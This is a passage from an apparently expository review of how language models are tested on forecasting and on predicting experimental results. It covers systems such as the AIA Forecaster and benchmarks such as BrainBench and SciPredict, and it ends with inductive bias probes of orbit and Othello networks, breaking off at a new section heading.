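The leading entries are systems built around one or more language models. Bastani and colleagues describe two. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question, web search and a programming tool, and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's software broke each question into smaller ones, searched for recent news and combined forecasts from two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. If the result differed a lot from the market price, a language model could revise it. This revision step alone improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the system's gap to the superforecasters at the time.

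The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, works in three stages:

1. Ten copies of a model research the question separately, and each gives a probability.
2. A supervising model looks for disagreements between them, such as two different figures for how often similar events happen, and searches for evidence to settle them. The system uses its revised forecast only if the supervisor is highly confident in the change, and otherwise keeps the average of the ten.
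3. A formula raises the odds to the power √3, which turns 70% into 81% and 30% into 19%. Alur and colleagues added this step because language models tend to hedge towards 50%.

On the 2024 ForecastBench questions, a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.118. Averaging ten forecasts lowered it to 0.114, and applying the correction formula to the average lowered it to 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Like similar corrections, the formula improves reliability but not resolution, so it can move a system from just behind the superforecasters to just ahead without making it better at distinguishing likely from unlikely events. The formula would help the superforecasters too, but Alur and colleagues report that their system stays ahead even when the superforecasters get the correction that improves their score most. The test used past questions, and an estimated 1.65% of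 the search results revealed later information, though discarding suspect forecasts hardly changed the score.

Murphy's experiments show that the choice of model may explain little of the variation in scores. He gave three models the same search tools and starting information, and their indexes were 70.2 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 70.3 (Gemini 3 Flash) and 71.2 (GPT-5.4). He then required each model to keep a running summary of the evidence with a current probability. This raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's index by 3.0 points, three times the original spread between the models, but did not help GPT-5.4. For one database of economic and weather statistics, his full system replaces the language model with a simple program that looks up similar past cases, because the model handled seasonal data such as temperatures badly.

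### Separating the model from its tools

To isolate the model's own contribution, researchers could give one model the same live questions under eight conditions, covering every combination of search on or off, market price shown or hidden, and recalibration applied or not. With search off and the price hidden, the model has only its weights and the question. The researchers would fit the recalibration on earlier questions and average the same number of forecasts in each condition. They would also score the market price alone and the historical rate alone.

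Alur and colleagues came closest to this design. They varied search and price together on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, without showing the model any prices it might find by searching:

| Brier score | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Price hidden | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Price shown | 0.103 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. A model given the price but unable to search therefore did worse than the price alone, while a model that could search but was not given the price did better. Search improved the score by 0.031 when the price was hidden and by 0.028 when it was shown. This suggests that showing the price only slightly reduces the effect of search, although Alur and colleagues conclude that it greatly reduces it. Differences this small are uncertain with only 76 questions.

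Alur and colleagues also ran the system on live markets in August 2025, with market prices hidden from it. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, while the market price scored 0.111. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so without search the model was confidently wrong on many questions. Markets that close so soon may depend unusually heavily on the latest news, which would exaggerate the value of search. Another 1,750 markets were still open, so the researchers compared those forecasts with market prices instead. The mean squared difference was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without.

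The best evidence that the system adds something to the market comes from a harder set of 322 past markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. The system scored 0.126 and the price 0.111. Alur and colleagues then looked for the best mixture of the two:

mixture = *w* × system's forecast + (1 − *w*) × price.

If the system only repeated the price with random errors, the best *w* would be zero. The best *w* was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47, and the mixture scored 0.106, better than either forecast alone. The interval may be too narrow, because the five forecasts for each market share one outcome. Still, the system seems to have used some information that the market missed or underweighted.

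Alur and colleagues tested recalibration separately, so their study did not cover all eight conditions, and none of the others here did either. Even a full set of results would not show that a model had relied on a particular concept, because a model can do well on market questions by learning only that dramatic events rarely happen. In Murphy's sample, 12% of the questions resolved as "yes", so always forecasting 12% would have earned a Brier score of 0.106. To attribute a model's success to a concept such as "ceasefire", researchers would need questions on which the concept leads to a different forecast from both the historical rate and the market price.

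### Errors that news can introduce

Search does not help every model. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from the first half of 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news extracts from before each question's date. Overall, news raised GPT-5's accuracy from 63% to 66% and lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 by two to four percentage points. Chance could explain changes of this size. The changes within single topics were larger, but each topic had only 25 questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 40% to 68% on finance, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment.

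Karkar and Chopra describe three kinds of error in which a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one after reading the news:

- **Recency bias:** Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13, a model first said no because the index had little time to rise that far. After reading about record highs, it said yes.
- **Trusting rumours:** Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model said no until it read headlines calling such a rise likely. The question required the tariffs to be in force by the deadline.
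- **Changing the meaning of a term:** Asked whether applications for MATS would open in March, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme. The news extracts were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and with them the model answered about the trade fair.

Their calibration figures are harder to trust. One model answered "no" with a confidence of 0.34, which looks like a 34% chance of "yes", while another "no" came with a confidence of 0.85, which looks like an 85% chance of "no". A Brier score that treats both numbers as the probability of "yes" would rate the second answer poorly even if "no" was correct.

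In the MATS example, the model used the right concept until search results led it to another. A forecast from a system with search, whether good or wrong, is therefore weak evidence about whether the underlying model has a concept.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Most benchmark questions ask what will happen. Conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win in the next US election would change the chance of a stock market crash, come closer to the what-if test of understanding. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts its author consulted thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions but expected gradual improvement. The institute is working on a better measure.

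An AI system can make good conditional forecasts without understanding causes. A failing economy might both help the Democrats win and make a crash more likely, in which case their victory would predict a crash without causing it. It is hard to tell from live events whether a victory caused a crash, because only one party wins and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. In an experiment, researchers can test for causation by choosing at random which cases to treat and comparing them with the rest.

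## Predicting the results of new experiments

Predicting an experiment's result is close to answering a what-if question, because researchers change one thing and compare the outcome with cases they left alone. The results of two tests of whether language models can do this seem to conflict. On BrainBench, models picked the real result of a neuroscience study 81.4% of the time, while neuroscientists did so 63.4% of the time. On SciPredict, newer models correctly predicted only 14% to 26% of results in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts got about 20% right, but unlike the models, they could tell which results were predictable.

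### BrainBench: picking the real abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different main result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. Test-takers saw both versions and had to pick the real one, so guessing would score 50%.

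The study compared 171 neuroscientists with 15 language models. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on a given abstract raised the human score to just 66.2%. Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as much larger ones. Further training on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022 raised the score of one of them, Mistral 7B, from 83% to 86%.

The models did not answer a question in words. The researchers calculated each version's perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

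perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens)),

where *t* is the number of tokens and *xᵢ* is the *i*th token. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Since the two versions are identical up to the first altered word, the difference comes from that word and the text after it.

Luo and colleagues used the gap between the two perplexities as a measure of the model's confidence. They ranked the abstracts by this gap and divided them into 20 bins. For every model, accuracy tended to be higher in the bins with larger gaps, so the models' confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The experts were also right more often when they felt more confident. The study calls this calibration, but a ranking doesn't give probabilities that can be compared with how often the answers were right.

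Taken literally, the perplexities imply a probability. Suppose both versions of an abstract are 300 tokens long and equally likely beforehand to be the real one. The odds that the less surprising version is real are then the higher perplexity divided by the lower, raised to the power 300. A 1% gap gives odds of about 20 to 1, or a 95% chance. If most gaps were at least that large, a model that is right 81% of the time would be badly overconfident. Recalibration on separate abstracts could correct this.

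### A SciPredict task in full

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 405 tasks with web search switched off. Half the tasks are from biology and a quarter each from physics and chemistry. 40% are multiple-choice, 32% require a free-form answer and 28% require a number. The researchers hired scientists to base the tasks on experiments published after 31 March 2025, so that the papers would be newer than the models' training data. Some of the models came out late in 2025, so a few papers may have leaked into their training, but a leak should have raised their scores.

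One of the free-form tasks concerns how mice unlearn fear. Dopamine-releasing nerve fibres run from the midbrain to the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward. Researchers made the ends of these fibres sensitive to light, so that blue light activated them in some mice and green light inhibited them in others. Control mice carried only a fluorescent marker. The researchers aimed the light at either the posterior part of the region, where neurons respond to reward, or the anterior part, where neurons respond to threats.

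On the first day, each mouse spent about three minutes in a chamber and then received three mild electric shocks. On the second day, it spent 45 minutes in the chamber without shocks, which normally teaches mice to stop freezing in fear, a process called extinction. After five minutes, the researchers began eight cycles of three minutes with light and two minutes without. On the third day, they put the mouse back for ten minutes to test how well it remembered the extinction. On the second and third days, they measured how much of each five-minute block the mouse spent freezing.

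The task asks how activating and inhibiting the fibres in each part affected extinction and memory, compared with the control mice. In one version of the test, the model also receives background facts chosen by an expert:

- During extinction, an animal learns something new that helps it control its fear. Researchers often study this by conditioning animals.
- Anterior neurons encode negative experiences and drive avoidance, while posterior neurons encode positive ones and drive approach.
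- Dopamine activity when an expected shock fails to arrive can start extinction, and extinction requires it.
- Activating the fibres tests whether this pathway is sufficient for the effect, and inhibiting them tests whether it is necessary.
- Less freezing means more successful extinction.

The grading guide breaks the correct answer into seven statements. Activating the posterior fibres sped up extinction and improved memory of it, while inhibiting them impaired both. Activating the anterior fibres increased freezing later in the session and worsened memory, but inhibiting them had no reliable effect.

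Someone who understands dopamine as a teaching signal could work out the posterior results from the background facts. The last result is harder to predict. Inhibiting the anterior fibres didn't improve extinction, although it would be natural to expect that it would, since activating them makes extinction worse.

### Why the scores are so far apart

BrainBench would have reduced this study to one choice between two finished abstracts, while SciPredict requires the model to produce the whole pattern itself. If a forecaster gets each of the seven statements right 81.4% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all seven right only 24% of the time. A forecaster with the same skill could therefore score 81% on BrainBench and 24% on SciPredict if the grader requires all seven to be right.

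Questions with numerical answers were the hardest. One is about how much the output of an optical device drifts over 16 minutes, and correct answers range from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels. A model that correctly predicts a large drift but answers 6 decibels gets no credit. The accepted ranges vary a lot in strictness. For another question, about how fast a light-sensitive material responds, any answer from 0.0002 to 0.0042 seconds counts as correct, a twentyfold range.

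Sehwag and colleagues tested the effect of the format by also asking the multiple-choice questions in free form, without the options. Accuracy fell for nearly all the models. Recognising the right result is therefore easier than producing it, and multiple-choice scores are too high as estimates of how well a model would predict without options.

Someone who guessed randomly on the multiple-choice tasks, which have three or four options, and got every other task wrong would score 10% to 13% overall. The weakest model scored barely above that. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 25.3% without background facts. The experts scored 20.2% (82 of 405 tasks), with a 95% interval of about 17% to 24%, so chance could explain much of the best model's lead over them.

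BrainBench also covers only neuroscience, but this is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because the experts scored 23% and the best model scored 24% on SciPredict's biology tasks. The experts found chemistry particularly hard and got 9% right.

### Confidence and predictability

After each SciPredict prediction, the models and experts rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They also rated feasibility, meaning how predictable the result was without running the experiment. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever ratings they gave. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on tasks they considered infeasible to about 80% on those they considered very feasible, and it also rose with their confidence. Like the perplexity gaps in BrainBench, these ratings are not probabilities, so they can show resolution but not calibration.

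The 80% figure can apply only to a minority of the tasks, because the experts' overall score was no higher than 20%. If accuracy was at least 5% on the other tasks, the top group contained at most about a fifth of all tasks.

One expert's answer suggests how the experts made their predictions. The task asked for a ratio describing how the number of protons varied between collisions of gold nuclei. The expert rated the task very feasible, and answered 0.4 because an earlier phase of the same experiment had measured about 0.4. The answer was barely correct, since the accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. Knowing which experiments have close precedents helps a laboratory decide which ones it can skip. But tasks with close precedents are also the least novel, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence that a concept applies beyond known cases.

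The models were also more accurate on tasks the experts considered feasible, but their own confidence ratings didn't reflect which results they predicted better. Numerical tasks were much harder than multiple-choice ones, so a model could have produced useful ratings from the question format alone, by lowering its confidence whenever a task asked for a number.

BrainBench and SciPredict measured confidence differently, which may explain part of the contrast between their results. BrainBench used the probabilities that models assigned to the texts, whereas SciPredict used the models' stated ratings, which tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Post-training can also make a model's confidence less reliable, but it can't be the whole explanation, because BrainBench included several chat models and their perplexity gaps still tracked accuracy. To separate the causes, researchers could give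 the same models the same multiple-choice tasks and compare the probabilities of the options with the stated ratings. Until someone does, SciPredict is good evidence against trusting these models' ratings, but weaker evidence that the models contain no useful information about which results they can predict.

### What background knowledge adds

The table compares five models with the experts. The last column gives average confidence without background facts.

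| | Accuracy, no background | Accuracy, experts' background | Accuracy, model's own background | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3% | 27.3% | 25.4% | 4.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.1% | 27.3% | 25.1% | 3.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6% | 26.9% | 19.2% | 4.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 19.0% | 3.58 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 16.6% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 4.73 |
| Human experts | 20.2% | 21.0% | – | 2.98 |

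Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that accuracy usually falls when models write their own background facts first, but among these five models it clearly fell only for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Qwen 3 235B was the most confident of the five and the least accurate.

Missing knowledge explains only part of the benefit. Sehwag and colleagues turned the background facts into questions and found that every model could already answer more than 70% of them. When they removed the facts each model had answered correctly, nearly all models were less accurate than with the full list, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 26.9% to 23.2%. A model can therefore have a relevant fact in its weights and fail to use it unless the prompt includes it.

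The experts who chose the facts knew how each experiment had turned out, which may also explain some of the 3-point gain. In the fear task, for example, the list includes the fact that posterior neurons encode positive experiences, which matters because of what the researchers found. A scientist planning the experiment would have had to pick this fact out from many others that might have been relevant.

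The newest models in the study are from late 2025, and later ones may do better. Across the 15 models, accuracy on SciPredict had a correlation of 0.46 with accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. This suggests that better general reasoning should help somewhat, though the correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between models. A fair test of newer models would need new experiments, because the papers used in SciPredict are now old enough to be in those models' training data, and Sehwag and colleagues have published the tasks with their answers.

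### Does BrainBench reward spotting inconsistent text?

Scientists write an abstract after they know the result. The opening sentences often introduce the brain region that turned out to matter, and the closing sentences interpret what happened. Changing the result can make it fit these sentences slightly less well. A model could then pick the real abstract because it is more coherent, even if the model couldn't predict the result from the methods alone.

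Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this when they made the test. Writers had to change every sentence that would give the original result away, and the altered abstract had to be factually wrong but coherent. This was difficult. When the researchers had GPT-4 write another 100 cases, they gave it a list of its earlier mistakes, including that most of its changes contradicted the conclusion. Experts checked the final cases, but a language model might pick up clues too faint for them to notice.

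The researchers also ran two controls. In the first, they gave the models only the sentences that contained the altered results, without the background and methods. Accuracy fell sharply, so the models were not simply choosing the result that sounds more plausible on its own. In the second, they replaced sentences with others from abstracts in the same subfield. Accuracy fell again, which means general neuroscience context can't replace the study's details.

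These controls show that the models used the rest of the abstract, but not how they used it. They could have predicted the result from the methods, or only detected a clash between the altered result and the framing. A more direct test would cut off both versions of the abstract after the first altered phrase and compare only the probability of that phrase. This would remove the conclusions as a clue, though the opening sentences might still hint at the result.

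The models might also have seen the original abstracts in training and memorised them. To check, Luo and colleagues compared each text's perplexity with how well an ordinary program could compress it. A text that the model predicts well but that is hard to compress has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, for models with known training data, scientific articles looked much the same whether or not they had been in that data. The check may therefore miss an abstract that appears once in the training data, even though it can detect a famous speech that appears many times.

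Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have appeared online before training ended. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test abstracts, and it still beat the experts. The high scores evidently do not depend on memorised answers, so how the models used the framing is the more important question.

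### Models trained on reversed text

For *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. They trained some versions on the normal text and others on text reversed letter by letter, so that "neuron" became "noruen" and each paper began with its last sentence. The reversed models did about as well on BrainBench as the normal ones. The smallest reversed model, with 124 million weights, matched the human experts, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them.

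In a follow-up, *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), who include some of the earlier study's authors, found two errors in this comparison. The earlier study had left out the marker that begins each text, so the normal models never had to predict the first token and the reversed ones never had to predict the last. It had also split the normal and reversed texts into different tokens. The follow-up corrected both errors and reversed the order of the tokens instead of the letters. Normal and reversed models again performed alike on BrainBench, but the follow-up did not replicate the earlier finding that reversed models agreed less with human experts about which abstracts were difficult. The correlations with the experts were 0.12 for normal models and 0.10 for reversed ones.

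The follow-up also proves that an ideal model would give a text the same perplexity in either order. For a text of two words, A and B, the chain rule of probability gives

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B).

The same holds for longer texts, because the probabilities in either order multiply to the probability of the whole text. In practice, the normal models had slightly lower perplexities than the reversed ones, and the gap grew with model size.

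A reversed model starts with the conclusions and works back to the methods, so it never predicts a result from the methods that produced it. Its success on BrainBench shows that the benchmark measures how well all parts of an abstract fit together. A high score may still reflect real knowledge of neuroscience, since a model that can match methods with their likely results has learned something about the brain, or at least about the literature. But the score doesn't show that the model could predict the outcome of a planned experiment, as SciPredict requires.

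### Surveys and AI research

Social-science experiments are a more favourable case. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 476 measured effects. Such an experiment might compare the opinions of people who have read an argument for a policy with those of people who haven't. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of Americans with different backgrounds and calculated the predicted effects from those answers. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which was at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. For unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90.

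These studies came after GPT-4's training data, but the data covered their subject well, because they contain a huge number of written reactions to arguments. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted effects were the right size. Doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, but a campaign relying on the doubled predictions would expect to persuade twice as many people.

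In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two AI research ideas, such as two ways to get around a model's safety training, performed better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 further on about 6,000 pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On 1,585 other pairs, published after GPT-4.1's original training cutoff, the system was right 77% of the time. On pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while human experts scored 48.9%, about the same as guessing.

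Models without the extra training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even with the search tool. These questions have two options, as BrainBench's do, so the two-option format alone does not produce a high score. BrainBench differs in showing the models a finished abstract, with an interpretation written by people who knew the result, while Wen and colleagues show only the ideas. The two tests also differ in their fields and in how the model's answer is read off, so this comparison supports the objection to BrainBench but does not prove it.

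Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished research ideas, including some written by an AI, and it chose the better idea 63.6% of the time. This is a stricter test of novelty than the published pairs, because researchers mostly publish ideas that worked, and a system trained on published papers could learn what a publishable idea looks like.

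## Testing which concept a model extrapolates from

A correct prediction about an experiment rarely shows which concept produced it, partly because nobody knows all the rules that govern, say, a mouse's brain. Researchers can learn more from small artificial worlds whose rules they know completely, such as simulated orbits and board games. If a network predicts such a world well, researchers can give it a new task there and check whether it relies on the true rules. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind, called an inductive bias probe.

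Unlike the probes described earlier, an inductive bias probe ignores the activations and examines how a network extends a few examples to new cases.

### How the inductive bias probe works

Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a set of states and a rule, φ, that assigns each input *x* to a state φ(*x*). In the board game Othello, for example, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the resulting board. The procedure has five steps:

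1. Choose a world model to test for.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, so that inputs in the same state always share a label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network (train it further) on a small set of labelled inputs.
4. Have the copy predict the labels of other inputs.
5. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy of the original network. Vafa and colleagues used 100 sets of 100 examples.

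Because the labels are random, the network cannot have learned them in its original training. It has to extend them from the examples, and how it does so depends on which inputs it treats as alike. The probe doesn't measure accuracy, because a few examples leave the labels of many states open. It measures how often two inputs get the same prediction:

R-IB = P(*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

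D-IB = 1 − P(*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)).

Here *f* is the fine-tuned network, and the probabilities are averages over many pairs of inputs and many sets of random labels. R-IB (inductive bias towards respecting state) is high if inputs in the same state get the same prediction. D-IB (inductive bias towards distinguishing state) is high if inputs in different states often get different predictions.

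### An example with four inputs and two states

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line, and each move is "left", "right" or "stay". Four sequences of moves lead to two positions:

| Input | Moves | Position | Last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | right, stay, stay | 2 | stay |
| *x*₂ | stay, stay, right | 2 | right |
| *x*₃ | stay, right, right | 3 | right |
| *x*₄ | right, right, stay | 3 | stay |

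A researcher gives each position a random label and fine-tunes the network on *x*₁ and *x*₃. Like green and grue, "position" and "last move" fit these two examples equally well. A network that extrapolates from position gives *x*₂ the same label as *x*₁, while one that extrapolates from the last move gives it the label of *x*₃.

The position network always gives the same label to two inputs at the same position, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is only 0.5, because the two positions have the same random label half the time. The last-move network gives *x*₁ and *x*₂ the same label only when the random labels for the two last moves match, which happens half the time. The same is true of *x*₃ and *x*₄, so its R-IB is 0.5. Of the four pairs at different positions, two share a last move and always get the same label, and the other two get the same label half the time. The average is 75%, so its D-IB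 is 0.25.

| Network | R-IB | D-IB | R-IB, rescaled | D-IB, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolates from position | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Extrapolates from last move | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always predicts 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses randomly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The rescaled columns use 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB, so a perfect network scores 1 on both. Vafa and colleagues also rescale their scores, but they don't give a formula and describe the scale inconsistently. In the appendix, they write that 0 means perfect accuracy and 1 means random guessing, but also that larger values mean a stronger bias towards the state. In the caption of their main table, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, which fits the rest of the paper. Some of the published R-IBs are far below 0.5, so the published values cannot be raw frequencies. If a share *p* of the inputs in a state get the label 1,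 two of those inputs get the same label with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is at least 0.5.

As the last two rows show, a useless network can get a perfect score on either measure, but not on both.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would go next. Newton explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues took a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler's ellipses do and tested whether it would extrapolate from the quantities in Newton's theory.

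They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that a network could predict the next bin the way a language model predicts the next word. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

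In Newton's theory, the state of a planet and its sun consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. Two orbits are almost never in exactly the same state, so the researchers used a version of the probe that measures how far apart the network's predictions for two orbits are. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state, then compared the distances between its predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. A network that extrapolated from the state would have produced similar distances to the oracle's, but this network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

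The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself, giving it the correct force at 1% of the recorded points for the eight planets of our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. An oracle that averaged the two labelled points with the most similar states predicted the forces well, so the labelled points contained enough information to predict the others.

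In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They then drew five samples of its predictions and had a program search for a formula that fitted each one:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
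| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

None of the five formulas contains both masses and the distance *r*, and three leave out the distance. Vafa and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. One network with fixed weights made all the predictions, and a search program will return some formula even for predictions that follow no simple law. The results do show that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, because the same search recovered that law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

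The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses in this test. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could infer it only from the few labelled forces. Not having the masses can't explain the network's failure on our own solar system, because there the researchers scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of 1, so the masses no longer mattered. In a follow-up, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses can be inferred from the paths. The results were nearly the same, and the search returned *m*₁/e^*r*.

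*From Observation to Insight* (2026) treats the orbit experiment as the starkest example of a gap between prediction and explanation. The experiment is also a clear example of one kind of novelty, a new question about a familiar system. The network predicted new orbits almost perfectly, so a test limited to orbits would not have revealed the gap.

### Positions on a line and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also tested five types of network on a walker like the one above and on Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The networks received only lists of moves, from about 20 million games, and learned to predict the next move. Their top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time in Othello and every time for the walker on a line with five positions.

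The Othello probe used 210 openings with the same ten moves in different orders. The order affects which discs change colour, so the openings can lead to different boards. A network that tracks only which squares are occupied cannot distinguish the openings after the tenth move.

Each cell in the table gives the result for a network fine-tuned from random weights, then the result for the same type of network after training on moves. The scores for the line cover five positions.

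| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

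On the line, training brought nearly all the scores closer to 1, but they remained well short of it and fell as the researchers added positions. The transformer did worst. The other four types process a sequence one step at a time and carry a running summary forward, which may make it easier to track a position.

The Othello results are harder to interpret. Training lowered D-IB for all five networks and did not raise the transformer's R-IB, so an untrained transformer did better overall than one trained on millions of games. All the networks had lower D-IB on Othello than on the line, but all except the LSTM had higher R-IB. Vafa and colleagues' statement that every network did worse on Othello is therefore true only of D-IB.

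A low D-IB is also weak evidence that a network lacks the concept of the board. Even if a network represents every square perfectly, two boards that differ by one disc will have nearly identical representations, and after fine-tuning on 100 examples the network will probably give them the same label. A low R-IB is stronger evidence, because a network whose predictions depended only on the board would always give the same label to two orders of moves that lead to the same board.

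The results also depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. When the researchers raised it from 10 to 500, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85, but its R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58. Both scores moved in the same directions for the other four networks. More examples should not make a network that relies on the board treat identical boards differently, so the networks were probably learning labels for particular sequences of moves.

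### Grouping boards by their legal moves

A network can predict a legal move without distinguishing between boards that allow exactly the same moves, so Vafa and colleagues suspected that their networks grouped such boards together. They fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board and found that, even when it got some discs wrong, its board often allowed the same moves as the real one.

They then split D-IB into two parts. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. The other networks also scored higher on pairs with different legal moves, both on Othello and on the line, where the middle positions allow all three moves and each end allows only two.

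Similarity could explain some of this gap. Boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common. On a line with five positions, pairs among the three middle positions are 1.3 steps apart on average, and the other pairs are 2.3 steps apart. A network that confuses neighbouring positions would produce a gap like this without grouping anything by legal moves. A fairer comparison would use pairs whose states differ by similar amounts.

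A network's training task plausibly affects which distinctions it learns. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* reports a controlled test of this using the coordinates of 5,075 cities. Networks trained on different geometric tasks about the same cities represented them in clearly different ways. When each network was trained on several tasks, the representations were more similar, even if the networks had no tasks in common. An Othello network that also had to predict the final score might therefore rely more on the whole board.

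### Do better probe scores predict better transfer?

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the probe predicts how well a network learns new tasks. They fine-tuned their Othello networks to predict three facts about the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. They summarised the probe results as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and found correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on the three tasks. They conclude that networks with better probe scores transfer better.

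However, they published the correlations without their signs. The correlations are negative for all three tasks when recalculated from the published tables, so a higher ratio went with *worse* transfer. Much of this comes from the untrained RNN, which was among the worst at the new tasks. It guessed almost randomly, which gave it a D-IB of 0.99 and a ratio of 0.228/0.010 = 22.8, while the other ratios were between 1.4 and 4.5. A ratio that is highest for a nearly random guesser is a poor summary, and these results do not support using it to predict transfer.

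Training on Othello moves improved accuracy on new questions in all 15 comparisons between a trained and an untrained network. The transformer's accuracy at predicting which colour has more discs rose from 75% to 96%. The networks had evidently learned something useful about the board, even though they did poorly on the probe. They may have done worse there because the probe's random labels depend on the whole board at once, while counting discs requires only the colour of each square.

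### The board in the activations

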